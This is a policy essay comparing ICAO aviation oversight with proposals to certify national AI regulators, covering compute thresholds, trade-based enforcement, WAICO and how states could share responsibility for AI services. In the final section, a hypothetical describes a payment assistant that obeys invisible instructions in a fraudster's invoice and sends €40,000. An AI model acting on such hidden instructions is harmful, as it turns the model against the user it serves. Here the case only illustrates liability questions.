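Many aviation rules are based on what accident investigators found, as happened after the mid-air collision of 2002. Yet of the eight areas that ICAO audits, states score lowest on accident investigation, averaging 56.1 per cent at the end of 2024. ICAO found that many still lack adequate laws, staff and money for the work. According to AVweb, IATA is concerned that late investigations are delaying safety improvements.

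Airlines would also have reasons to avoid crashes without ICAO, because crashes frighten customers and destroy expensive aircraft. These reasons probably explain why airlines often exceed the minimum standards.

ICAO has tried to estimate the effect of its audits. It compared the number of fatal accidents each year from 1975 to 2024 with the number expected if the accident rate had stayed at the lowest level it reached between 1975 and 1999. The actual number fell while traffic grew. ICAO attributes this partly to its audits and partly to better technology and other oversight measures.

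The projection assumes that without audits the rate would have stopped falling in 1999, after four decades of improvement, so it is less cautious than its use of the lowest rate suggests. If the projection had continued the earlier trend instead, the gap between the two lines would be much smaller. ICAO could learn more by checking whether accidents fell sooner in the countries it audited first than in similar countries it audited later.

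### Whether oversight scores predict accidents

Countries that score higher on ICAO's audits should have fewer accidents if the audits measure something that matters. In a report from around 2011, quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, ICAO wrote that effective implementation "was shown to correlate with accident rates". The quoted passage doesn't give the number of countries, the method or the size of the effect, so a government cannot use it to estimate how much safer its airlines would be if its score rose by ten points.

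A rough comparison of regions partly fits the claim. At the end of 2024, states in ICAO's two sub-Saharan African regions averaged 36 and 38 per cent for resolving safety problems, the lowest scores in the world. African airlines had about six times IATA's world accident rate in 2025. North Asian airlines had a very low rate, but their ICAO region averaged only 57 per cent. Part of the mismatch comes from averaging by state, which gives a Pacific island the same weight as China.

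Even a strong correlation between audit scores and low accident rates would not show that better oversight prevents accidents, because rich countries can afford newer aircraft, longer runways and better radar as well as more inspectors. Fatal accidents are also so rare that a small country may go decades without one, even if its regulator is incompetent. A study could pool many years of data, but a country's score can change by 15 or 20 points between audits, so a single score may not describe the whole period.

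Scores also do not always track accidents over time. In ICAO's North American, Central American and Caribbean region, the average score for resolving safety problems fell from 64.0 per cent in 2014 to 56.6 per cent in 2024, while flying worldwide became safer. A useful study would follow the same countries for many years and account for changes in income, fleet and type of flying.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

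Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017, and other countries had largely relied on its approval. The FAA in turn had relied on Boeing. American law allows the agency to authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check designs on its behalf, partly because the manufacturer has many more engineers who understand the aircraft. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not learn of the change. Boeing had a commercial motive to keep training short, since airlines save money if their 737 pilots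 can fly a new model without time in a simulator.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from ten aviation regulators and NASA, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The approval looked to the rest of the world like the judgement of the most experienced regulator, but for MCAS it rested mostly on Boeing's assessment of its own work.

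Other governments stopped relying on the FAA within three days of the second crash:

| March 2019 | What regulators did |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounded the aircraft first, and Indonesia followed. The FAA told other regulators that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the European Union and India announced suspensions. |
| 13 March | Canada grounded the aircraft, and the United States followed a few hours later. |

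No international body coordinated these decisions. Britain and the EU applied the ban to foreign airlines as well as their own, using the control over their airspace that states had kept in 1944. In another sign of how quickly trust had disappeared, Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to French investigators rather than American ones.

The system performed much worse in the months between the crashes. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond if the nose kept dropping. Other regulators generally accepted this, and the aircraft kept flying. Because countries rely on each other's work instead of repeating it, few regulators knew enough to disagree.

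In December 2020 the US Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS to the FAA, and the agency to approve the company employees who act on its behalf. The FAA had cleared a modified 737 MAX to fly the month before. European regulators did their own review before they let the plane return, and passenger flights in China did not resume until January 2023. Separate reviews make certification slower and more expensive, but they also make one regulator's mistake less likely to spread everywhere.

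These reforms did not prevent a different failure in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts needed to hold the panel in place. This time the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day.

ICAO's audits would probably not have caught either problem, because auditors look for laws, procedures and staff, and the FAA has more of these than almost any other regulator. On average, states score higher for airworthiness than for any other area ICAO audits.

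### Aircraft on two registers

In early 2022, Russian airlines were flying several hundred aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies. Most were registered in Bermuda, which made Bermuda responsible for their airworthiness. After Russia invaded Ukraine, EU sanctions required European lessors to end these leases. On 12 March Bermuda suspended the aircraft's airworthiness certificates because its inspectors could no longer check that they were safe to fly.

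Russia did not return most of the aircraft. Two days later it adopted a law that let its airlines put them on the Russian register and fly them with Russian certificates, although they were still registered in Bermuda. Article 18 of the Chicago Convention forbids dual registration. The rule matters because if two states register an aircraft, neither can be sure which should order a repair, and one may have no access to the aircraft.

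ICAO raised a significant safety concern about Russia in June 2022. By then the EU had banned 21 Russian airlines, and the FAA had downgraded Russia to Category 2. The concern was still open at the end of 2024. Throughout this time the aircraft kept carrying passengers inside Russia, where they need no other government's permission to fly.

ICAO's warning had some effect abroad. The owners of a double-registered aircraft might have it seized in any country that respected the first registration, and China reportedly refused to admit such aircraft. In 2023 Russian insurers began paying the leasing companies that owned some of them, which let the companies give up their claims and made it possible to resolve the double registration. The owners' interest in compensation may have done more to correct the registers than ICAO's warning did.

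The threat of exclusion put little pressure on Russia because the EU, the United States and others had already closed their airspace to its airlines over the war. Russia could not have regained those routes by correcting its registers. Its airlines also had a large domestic market to rely on, which a small country's airlines would not have.

### The ruling on flight MH17

A surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. States added the article after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

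Under Article 84, a state that cannot settle a disagreement about the convention by negotiation can ask the ICAO Council to decide. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia over the downing of Flight MH17 in March 2022. Russia stopped taking part in the summer of 2024, according to Gwara Media's *Russia was found responsible for downing Malaysia Airlines MH17 flight in 2014*, but the Council continued without it. On 12 May 2025, the Council found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations. Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council vote on the Flight MH17 case* notes that the Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between member states.

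The Council issued its formal decision on 30 June, and Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025) reported that Russia called the ruling politically motivated and the evidence fabricated. The Council is open to the charge of political motivation because its members are governments, not judges. But the European Court of Human Rights, whose members are judges, also found Russia responsible in July 2025.

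The convention gives the Council little power to act on such a ruling:

- **Appeal (Articles 84 to 86).** A state can appeal to the International Court of Justice or to arbitration. Except in cases about whether an airline is complying with the convention, the appeal suspends the Council's decision until it is settled. The Court took two years over its previous appeals from the Council, which concerned a blockade of Qatar.
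- **Exclusion (Article 87).** The ban on airlines that defy a final decision does not fit the case, because a missile launch is the act of a state or an armed group.
- **Voting (Article 88).** Russia lost its seat on the Council in 2022, so a suspension would cost it only its vote in the Assembly.

None of these articles mentions compensation. Australia and the Netherlands therefore asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate over reparation, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025). Such an order could get Russia to negotiate but could not force it to pay compensation. The ruling gives the victims' families an official finding of responsibility, and other governments could cite that finding if they later negotiate with Russia.

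### ICAO's 2026 proposals

ICAO is trying to improve enforcement in a more modest area, the rules of the air. In October 2026 it reported that countries enforced these rules inconsistently and with poor coordination. Under Article 12, each state promises to ensure that aircraft over its territory, and its own aircraft anywhere, follow the applicable rules, and to prosecute those who break them. Enforcement often requires two governments to cooperate. If a foreign pilot breaks a rule over Britain and flies home, Britain may need the pilot's own regulator to act.

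CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'* reports that ICAO's Legal Committee recommended that ICAO publish its first guidance on applying Article 12 and set up a platform through which governments could report suspected violations to a named official in the other country. The committee also said that states could meet their duty through administrative penalties, civil actions or education, not only criminal prosecution. It suggested building on regional arrangements for mutual help. The proposals now go to the Council for review.

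The platform could help a government that wants to act but does not know whom to contact. It would do little about a government that refuses to act, because the proposals contain no new penalty for states. Stronger measures would need support from governments that might later face them. ICAO's director of legal affairs also said in September that geopolitical tensions were increasingly distracting its governing bodies.

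### Who has something to lose

Exclusion has worked best on governments whose regulators are weak and whose airlines want to fly abroad. Kyrgyzstan and Mexico could get the access they wanted by doing what the auditors asked.

The United States is a harder case, because no country threatened to shut out American airlines over the FAA's poor supervision of Boeing. But Boeing sells aircraft worldwide and needs foreign regulators to let them fly, so those regulators could keep the 737 MAX out of service in their countries until they were satisfied with the repairs. Other governments can therefore put real pressure on a powerful state through its exporters if they are willing and able to question its judgement, though in this case they did so only after two crashes. Russia in 2022 had no routes to protect in the countries that objected most, and its aircraft industry did not depend on selling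 there.

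## The proposal to certify national AI regulators

Exclusion from a market puts pressure on a government only if the government has something to lose there. Trager and eleven colleagues from universities, research institutes and Microsoft try to give nearly every government something to lose by tying certification to trade in AI and in goods made with it. Their proposal leaves several important choices open but is detailed enough to test.

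### Who would do what

The International AI Organization (IAIO) would develop standards for data centres, AI companies and the national authorities that regulate both. It would certify states that have put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them. National regulators would license companies and penalise violations, and certified states would use their own import laws to keep out AI from uncertified states.

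| Task | Civil aviation | IAIO proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Writing standards | ICAO's Council, with expert panels | The IAIO, with national regulators and industry |
| Checking states | ICAO audits them and publishes scores | The IAIO grants or withholds certification |
| Supervising companies | National authorities, some with help from a regional body | National regulators, or the IAIO at a state's request |
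| Excluding | Each state, if it chooses | Each participating state, possibly as a condition of its own certification |
| What is at stake | Routes and code-shares | Sales of AI and of goods made with it, and perhaps supplies of chips |

ICAO publishes percentages and leaves other governments to interpret them. The IAIO would have to decide whether each state passes. A pass-or-fail decision is more useful to a customs officer but likely to cause bigger disputes.

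The design also borrows from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, which audits states but cannot punish them. Ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that breaks key IMO standards. Ships from compliant states can also face costly inspections after dealing with the ports of a non-compliant one. The IAIO's import rule would likewise affect those who do business with a non-compliant state.

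The third model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Its assessors check both a country's laws and whether the country achieves 11 defined outcomes, and FATF puts weak performers on a "grey" or a "black" list. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. FATF's record is therefore better evidence that outside pressure changes laws than that the new laws reduce crime.

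Under the import rule, certified states would admit a product only if any AI used to develop it came from certified jurisdictions. If a German carmaker designed a gearbox with a model from an uncertified country, it might be unable to sell the car in much of the world, so it would probably choose another model. The rule would affect every exporter that uses the model, whereas an aviation ban affects an airline and its partners. It would also be much harder to apply than an aviation ban, because a gearbox carries no trace of the software used to design it.

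Certified states could also refuse to export advanced chips, models and other inputs to uncertified ones. Trager and colleagues point to existing export-control groups, such as those for missile and nuclear technology, whose members share information about sensitive sales and agree not to undercut one another's refusals. A state would need certification to receive such exports, but exporters could still refuse it chips for geopolitical reasons even if it met every standard. This makes joining less attractive.

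### The sample licensing rules

States could implement the standards in different ways. Trager and colleagues sketch one approach, in which each state requires three kinds of licence:

- **Models.** A developer would need a licence to train or release a model that takes more than a set number of calculations to train, for example 10^24 (a one followed by 24 zeros). Before training, it would tell the regulator about its methods, data and hardware. The developer or an outside tester would assess the risks. The regulator would control access to the finished model and require protection against copying and forbidden modifications.
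- **Companies.** A company that trains models with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to show that its systems are secure, that it follows guidance on sharing models and that it has obeyed the rules in the past. The report gives no number for this threshold.
- **Data centres.** An operator with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for every chip it buys, protect the models on its machines and report customers who train frontier models. It could not provide computing power to unlicensed companies or projects.

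The data-centre licence supports the other two. Trager and colleagues think computing power may be easier to control than algorithms or data, the other main inputs to AI, because two companies can't hold the same chip at once. A developer might not tell the regulator about a project, but it would struggle to train a very large model without a data-centre operator noticing.

The two sample thresholds are well matched. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023, can perform at most about 10^15 of the relevant calculations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, 1,000 chips need about 29 days to reach 10^24 calculations. A data centre just below its threshold could therefore train a model just above the threshold for models in about a month.

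A developer could also split the work between several small data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators consider how close together the chips are and how fast their connections are, and measure a centre's total computing capacity instead of counting chips. They also want new liability laws that penalise companies for irresponsible development, and suggest exploring an international registry that gives each AI chip a unique identifier.

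### How a threshold ages

Trager and colleagues say the threshold would need adjusting as algorithms improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. That means a developer can reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the computing power. About 3.27 years passed between the proposal's publication at the end of August 2023 and early December 2026, and 6^3.27 is about 350. A capability that took 10^24 operations in 2023 would now take:

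**10^24 ÷ 350 ≈ 2.9 × 10^21 operations**

At the speed assumed above, a single server with eight H100 chips could do this in about ten days. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the gain would be about 36-fold and the server would need about 100 days. Either way, neither the model licence nor the data-centre licence would apply. These figures are rough because the estimate is an average and small training runs may benefit less than large ones.

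What a developer can now build without a licence is a greater concern than easier access to a 2023 capability, which may not matter much if that capability was harmless. If the sixfold estimate is right, a model trained in late 2026 with just under 10^24 operations could match one that would have needed 3.5 × 10^26 in 2023, probably more than any developer had used by then.

The 10^24 threshold would probably still cover the leading models. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan's figure is only an upper limit, but it is a hundred times the IAIO's sample threshold, so a frontier model could use far less computation than that and still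 need a licence.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so by Kaplan's account it could already miss some of the most advanced models in the world. The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations.

Lowering the IAIO's threshold 350-fold would keep it tied to the same level of capability, but many more universities and small companies would need licences for models that endanger nobody. Raising the threshold to spare them would leave more capable models unlicensed. Computing power is therefore more useful for choosing which models to test than for determining which are dangerous. A threshold based on computing power also misses developers who add new abilities to an existing large model with little further training. Trager and colleagues accept that such systems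 may need regulation too.

Regulators would need accurate figures to keep the threshold up to date. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. An outsider who used them would underestimate how efficient the algorithms had become and so set the threshold too high. National regulators could require developers to disclose the true figures, but the IAIO would depend on those regulators to pass them on.

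### Why a state would have to enforce the bans

In the weaker version of the proposal, each state decides whether to write the import and export bans into its law. This creates a free-rider problem. Every certified state benefits if the others put pressure on an uncertified one, but each would prefer to keep trading with it, and the pressure disappears if enough of them keep trading.

In the stronger version, a state must enforce the bans to be certified itself. If Britain continued to import AI from an uncertified country, it would risk losing its own certification, and the other members would then have to shut out British AI. Britain could avoid that risk without enforcing the bans only by persuading the other members to change the rules. States usually need collective action to enforce rules, but Trager and colleagues write that here they would need it to avoid enforcement.

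Aviation has no general rule like this. A country that admits an airline banned by the EU does not lose its own access to Europe. Trager and colleagues say that required enforcement has worked well in parts of maritime regulation.

The stronger version is harder to launch, because governments must accept a duty to cut off trade without knowing in advance which countries it will affect. It can also collapse if a large state leaves, since the remaining members would have to stop importing that state's AI or lose their certification.

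If the largest state left, others could follow. Suppose five states account for 45, 20, 15, 10 and 10 per cent of the AI trade, and each wants access to as much of the market as possible. Once the largest state leaves, the second-largest can stay and trade with the other three (35 per cent) or leave and trade with the largest (45 per cent), so it leaves. The two states outside then account for 65 per cent of the market, which gives each remaining member a strong reason to join them.

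If the shares are 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent instead, the second-largest state keeps access to 45 per cent of the market by staying and only 30 per cent by leaving, so the group stays together. The outcome depends on the departing state's share of the market. A real government would also consider safety, alliances and how easily it could replace the missing models. Trager and colleagues expect that a key state's departure could reduce the agreement to its weaker version, if it survived at all.

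The duty to enforce could also make the IAIO's officials less frank. ICAO can give a large country a bad score without automatically disrupting its airlines. If withdrawing a certificate forced dozens of states to stop importing a country's AI, officials would have a strong reason to find that the country had narrowly passed. An intermediate status like FATF's grey list could help by letting the IAIO publish a warning before any ban took effect.

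Trager and colleagues support linking enforcement to trade by citing *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. This review of 224 studies found that treaties on trade and finance consistently worked, and that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice likely to improve other kinds of treaty. That is a good argument for giving an AI agreement some means of enforcement, but weaker evidence for a trade ban in particular, because countries that sign trade treaties usually want the trade for its own sake.

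### Monitoring for small states

A small country may have a large data centre or one promising AI company but too few specialists to supervise it. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor companies on behalf of any state that asks. If Kenya asked, IAIO staff would do the technical checks on Kenyan companies, and Kenya would impose any penalties. Kenya would save the cost of building a monitoring agency, updating it as the standards changed and protecting its data from hackers.

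The service would also make compliance more credible. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared the agency's nuclear inspections to an elevator company's and said that people have less faith in a certificate signed by the owner of the house.

The IAIO would also help states build regulators, as ICAO does. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and other countries donated courses. This help resolved a significant safety concern, but the EU did not remove all Kyrgyz airlines from its air safety list until 2026. An AI regulator might take as long to build, but the monitoring service would let a state begin trading in the meantime.

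However, the IAIO would then be certifying states based partly on its own inspections. Trager and colleagues expect states that use the service to be cheaper for the IAIO to certify, which is probably true but also gives it a reason to check them less carefully. The proposal assigns monitoring and certification to different organs of the IAIO, but an outside review of the monitoring staff would be a stronger safeguard.

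Some leading states might want to conduct their own inspections of foreign AI companies, much as the FAA assesses foreign regulators. The proposal allows this and suggests that states could make such inspections a condition of trade. Trager and colleagues warn that this would be controversial and could make IAIO certification less valuable, since a government has little reason to earn a certificate if American inspectors will come anyway.

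### National regulators as a barrier to leaks

The monitoring service is optional because the proposal relies on national regulators so that international inspectors can stay out of the leading AI companies. To judge whether a model is safe, an inspector may need to see how the developer trained it, including its algorithms and how it prepared its data. Staff could leak this information, or hackers could steal it. Trager and colleagues think such leaks would be likely if an international body inspected the most advanced companies.

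National regulators can keep such secrets from the IAIO, but a regulator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for spies. Its security therefore matters to other countries too, and the IAIO could reasonably make security part of certification.

The barrier disappears when a state uses the monitoring service, since the IAIO then inspects the companies directly. That matters little if the country has only modest AI firms, but it would matter a great deal if a leading developer trained its models in a data centre there. The host state might want the IAIO to do the inspections, while the developer's home government would want to keep it out.

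### The legal form and the board

ICAO is a UN agency created by treaty. Trager and colleagues are unsure whether the IAIO should be one, because the permanent members of the UN Security Council have less in common on AI than on aviation. They consider two alternatives, and their outline of the system describes the IAIO as an independent, non-profit organisation:

- **A private non-profit.** The model is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which manages the internet's domain names. It has been effective, but governments that want more influence over it often question its legitimacy.
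- **A public-private partnership.** Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries, has governments, companies and other groups on its board.

The IAIO could work without a treaty because its influence would come from national import laws. Certified states could write into those laws that they accept its certificates. This would be quicker than a treaty, but it would let any government withdraw by changing its own law, without giving notice to the others.

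Trager and colleagues want the board to include states with and without frontier AI, technical experts, and civil society. The IAEA reserves ten board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, as judged by the outgoing board. A similar rule for AI would give the leading states a reason to join and would change the membership as other countries caught up. But somebody would have to decide which countries were ahead, and governments might lobby for that status much as they do for ICAO Council seats.

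The board could also weight votes, for instance by the size of each economy, or decide by consensus. Trager and colleagues note that consensus tends to favour powerful states in practice, even though it sounds more equal. It would also work poorly for certification decisions if the state under examination had a vote.

### Starting with a few countries

The report recommends that a global summit agree on milestones for setting up the regime. Governments would settle its structure within six months of the summit and develop the standards separately. The report cites the founding of FATF as a precedent for speed, along with the Chicago conference, where 52 governments negotiated the aviation treaty in about a month. Britain hosted an AI summit in November 2023, but more than three years later no IAIO exists.

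As a fallback, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could agree on standards, certify one another and use their trade rules to draw in others. Friendly governments could move faster and would share sensitive information more readily. Their agreement could also speed up wider talks, because countries outside it would know the group could go ahead without them.

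However, countries that had no part in writing the standards might refuse to follow them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI could not be left to "a handful of countries", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A small group would also need to include enough of the world market for exclusion to hurt. The proposal's best compromise is probably a short set of safety standards for everyone and stricter ones within the group.

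### Later proposals

Two later proposals would give international officials more direct authority. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that sets a computing threshold above which developers need close oversight. Auditors would examine these developers' models, information security and internal governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The audits could expose a dangerous model that a weak national regulator had missed. But states would have to let outsiders into their leading companies, a problem that Trager and colleagues tried to avoid.

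The other comes from the legal scholar Jianyun Huang, writing in Völkerrechtsblog in July 2026. Huang wants a treaty body that sets binding standards for high-risk AI, monitors compliance and helps settle disputes. States would first sign a framework convention and then add detailed protocols as they reached agreement. A facility for evaluating frontier models would have its own protocol and voting rules. Poorer countries would benefit from a technology fund and shared computing power, which could give them a reason to join even if they had no AI to export.

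Huang argues that expert bodies such as ICAO can only recommend standards, so AI standards need the force of a treaty. But states can still break a treaty, as Russia did when it double-registered aircraft. The IAIO's trade bans are an attempt to make states comply.

Huang's comparison of two European laws is a more serious challenge to the IAIO. The EU's data protection law spread abroad because foreign companies had to follow it to keep their European customers. The EU AI Act relies on the same incentive but has had less influence so far, which suggests that even a market as large as Europe's may not spread AI rules abroad quickly.

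### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026 governments founded an international AI organisation very different from the one proposed here. Representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai on 16 July to sign an agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). China had proposed WAICO a year earlier. It is an intergovernmental body outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

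More countries followed, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By early August the total was 37, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The list includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, but not the United States or any EU member.

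The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) reviews the agreement article by article and lists WAICO's functions under Article 3. The article limits WAICO to civilian AI, as the IAIO proposal does for its own organization. WAICO is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help them build expertise, encourage open-source development, and coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards. None of these functions gives it the power to certify states, audit their regulators or require members to restrict trade.

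Huang's article appeared eight days after the signing and proposes an organisation with the same name, so the two are easy to confuse. The table shows how they differ.

| | IAIO proposal | Huang's proposal for WAICO | WAICO's actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Minimum standards for national regulation | Binding standards for high-risk AI | Coordination of members' rules and technical standards |
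| Checks on states | Certification | Compliance monitoring | None listed |
| Means of enforcement | Import bans, and possibly export bans | Treaty obligations | None listed |
| Help for poorer states | Monitoring service and loans of experts | Technology fund and shared computing power | Training and access to technology |

WAICO's members make decisions in its Council, which seeks consensus but can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 37 countries ratify the agreement, 25 will make a quorum, and 17 votes will be enough to pass a decision when only those 25 vote. The agreement needs just three ratifications to enter into force, so a few countries could make the early decisions. Magliveras warns that the organisation's future will be in doubt if few others ratify. A member can leave with a year's notice. A similar delay would be useful in the IAIO, because the remaining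 states would have time to negotiate before they had to cut off trade.

The Council may also accept money from companies and individuals if it does not distort WAICO's purposes. This is a reasonable way to pay for training courses, but it would be a serious conflict of interest for an organisation that certified those companies' regulators.

The Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could perhaps set one up to review national regulators with their consent. Trade bans would suit WAICO much less, because it exists largely to widen access to AI and its stated purposes include a non-discriminatory environment for AI development. Many of its members joined to obtain technology and would gain little from a rule that stopped them buying it. The two largest AI powers also disagree on the basic approach. At a UN meeting that month, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle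 breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

WAICO could still influence national rules without any power to enforce them. CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, argues that such organisations train officials, set technical standards and build networks, which gradually shapes what governments regard as good practice. ICAO also had no universal audits for its first half-century, but states could refuse one another's airlines throughout that time. WAICO's members have not agreed to anything comparable for AI.

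## Which state should answer for an AI system

Trager and colleagues propose banning imports of AI "from" uncertified jurisdictions, but a single AI product may involve several countries. A developer may train a model in one country and run it in another, while a firm in a third sells it. Governments have to settle what each state is responsible for before anyone can certify states. Aviation has long faced this problem because airlines lease aircraft across borders.

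### One aircraft, four states

The state of design is the country whose regulator approves an aircraft type, as the United States did with the 737 MAX. Under Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, a country that registers its first aircraft of a type informs the state of design, which must then send that country any mandatory safety information about the type.

The state of registry answers for the airworthiness of each aircraft on its register and for the crew's licences. The state of the operator, where the airline has its principal place of business, certifies the airline and answers for how it flies. These duties overlap, as ICAO (2005) explained in a study of how liberalised air travel affects safety. The state of registry issues or validates a pilot's licence, while the state of the operator makes sure the pilot stays competent. The state of the operator also approves the list of equipment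 that may be out of order at take-off, but the list must comply with the state of registry's airworthiness rules.

The state of arrival may inspect the aircraft and its papers. A valid certificate of airworthiness does not prove that the aircraft is fit to fly that day, because regulators do not normally suspend a certificate over a temporary fault. The state of arrival can detain a damaged aircraft if it immediately tells the state of registry, which then decides whether the aircraft is airworthy.

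### Leased aircraft and registries of convenience

Responsibility is easy to trace when the same state registers an aircraft and oversees its operator, but leasing can involve several states. In one of ICAO's examples, an aircraft registered in state A is leased to state B, then subleased to state C for flights to state D. ICAO called this a "cascade of States" and wanted each flight to have one clearly identified state as its point of contact.

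Owners can also choose a register for convenience, which the shipping industry calls using a flag of convenience. Some do it for tax reasons, which ICAO considered a lesser problem if the states involved agree on who inspects the aircraft. Others want a state with little or no oversight. If the aircraft rarely returns to that state, it may fly for years without a proper inspection.

Article 83 *bis* of the Chicago Convention offers a partial remedy. ICAO's Assembly approved it in 1980, but it did not enter into force until 1997. When an airline leases a foreign-registered aircraft, the state of registry may transfer some or all of its duties to the state of the operator. These duties cover the rules of the air, radio licences, airworthiness and crew licences. The state of registry no longer answers for the duties it has transferred.

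Other countries have to know about the transfer before it affects them. Either ICAO registers and publishes the agreement, or one of the two states informs the other countries directly. According to Vaugeois's *Article 83 bis and the Registration of Aeronautical Agreements* (2026), the aircraft must also carry a certified summary of the agreement, so an inspector at a foreign airport can see which state to call.

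By early 2026, 182 states had joined the protocol that added Article 83 *bis*, up from 166 in ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2015). Joining only allows a state to make Article 83 *bis* agreements, and in March 2005 ICAO knew of 114 in force, involving 34 states. Its public register now has more than 5,500 entries, but these include other kinds of aviation agreement.

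Bermuda's aviation regulator promotes the agreements as a source of safety, efficiency and international credibility (BCAA, 2025). Yet Bermuda was still responsible for most of the leased aircraft that Russia kept in 2022, even though its inspectors could no longer reach them. Moving responsibility to the operator's state puts inspectors closer to the aircraft, but that state may be less competent or less willing to ground its own airline.

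### The four states behind an AI service

An AI service can also involve four states. The state of development is where the developer trains and controls the model, and the state of hosting is where the data centres that run it are. The state of deployment is where the firm that sells a product built on the model is based. The state of use is where the product's users are.

| State | Closest aviation role | What its regulator can see | What it can stop | What it cannot do |
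|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Design | Training methods, test results, security of the weights | Training, release and the developer's own service | Recall copies that others hold |
| Hosting | Registry, loosely | Chips, customers, amount of computing | Servers on its territory | Stop the same model running elsewhere |
| Deployment | Operator | The product's design, safeguards and complaints | Sales and updates of the product | Repair a flaw inside the model |
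| Use | Arrival | The harm, and the product's behaviour from outside | Local sales and business | Inspect companies and servers abroad |

No state connected to an AI system closely matches an aircraft's state of registry. An aircraft is a single object with one valid registration, whereas copies of a model can run in twenty countries at once without any official record of where they are. The state of hosting comes closest because it controls the physical machines. But a developer with spare capacity elsewhere can move the service in hours, so a state that inspects strictly may lose the business.

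### A theft in country D

Suppose a developer in country A trains a model and runs it in data centres in B. A firm in C builds the model into an assistant that pays bills for small shops. A fraudster emails a shopkeeper in D an invoice containing instructions in invisible text, and the assistant follows them and sends the fraudster €40,000. Either company could have prevented the loss. The developer knew that the model sometimes followed instructions hidden in documents, and the firm had let the assistant make payments without asking the shopkeeper.

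Governments could divide the work in at least three ways. Under a developer rule, state A answers for the model wherever anyone uses it. Under a market rule, state D sets the conditions for everything sold to its residents. Under a control rule, each duty goes to the state whose company can carry it out. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) similarly recommends that responsibility reflect each actor's real control, access to information and ability to respond.

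| Task | Developer rule | Control rule | Market rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A | A for the model, C for the assistant | D |
| Security | A | A for the developer's weights, B for the data centres, C for customer accounts | D |
| Incident reporting | Reports go to A | C collects reports and passes them to A and B | Reports go to D |
| Recall | A orders the model's withdrawal | C withdraws the assistant, A has the model repaired, B can shut down servers | D stops local sales |
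| Liability | A's courts | The courts of each company's home state | D's courts |

The developer rule is the simplest, because it is clear which government is responsible. But A's regulator might test the model thoroughly and never learn that a firm in C had given it access to bank accounts. The regulator also has no right to enter B's data centres. The shopkeeper would have to sue in a foreign court. A would pay for inspections that mostly protect people abroad, so it might not do enough of them. A developer could move to A to take advantage of the light inspection, which would make A a registry of convenience.

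The market rule lets D protect its own residents and lets the shopkeeper sue at home. But if fifty countries adopted it, the developer could face fifty sets of tests for the same model. D also cannot inspect the servers in B and may be unable to collect damages from a firm with no assets in D. A company might also ignore a small country's demands or stop selling there.

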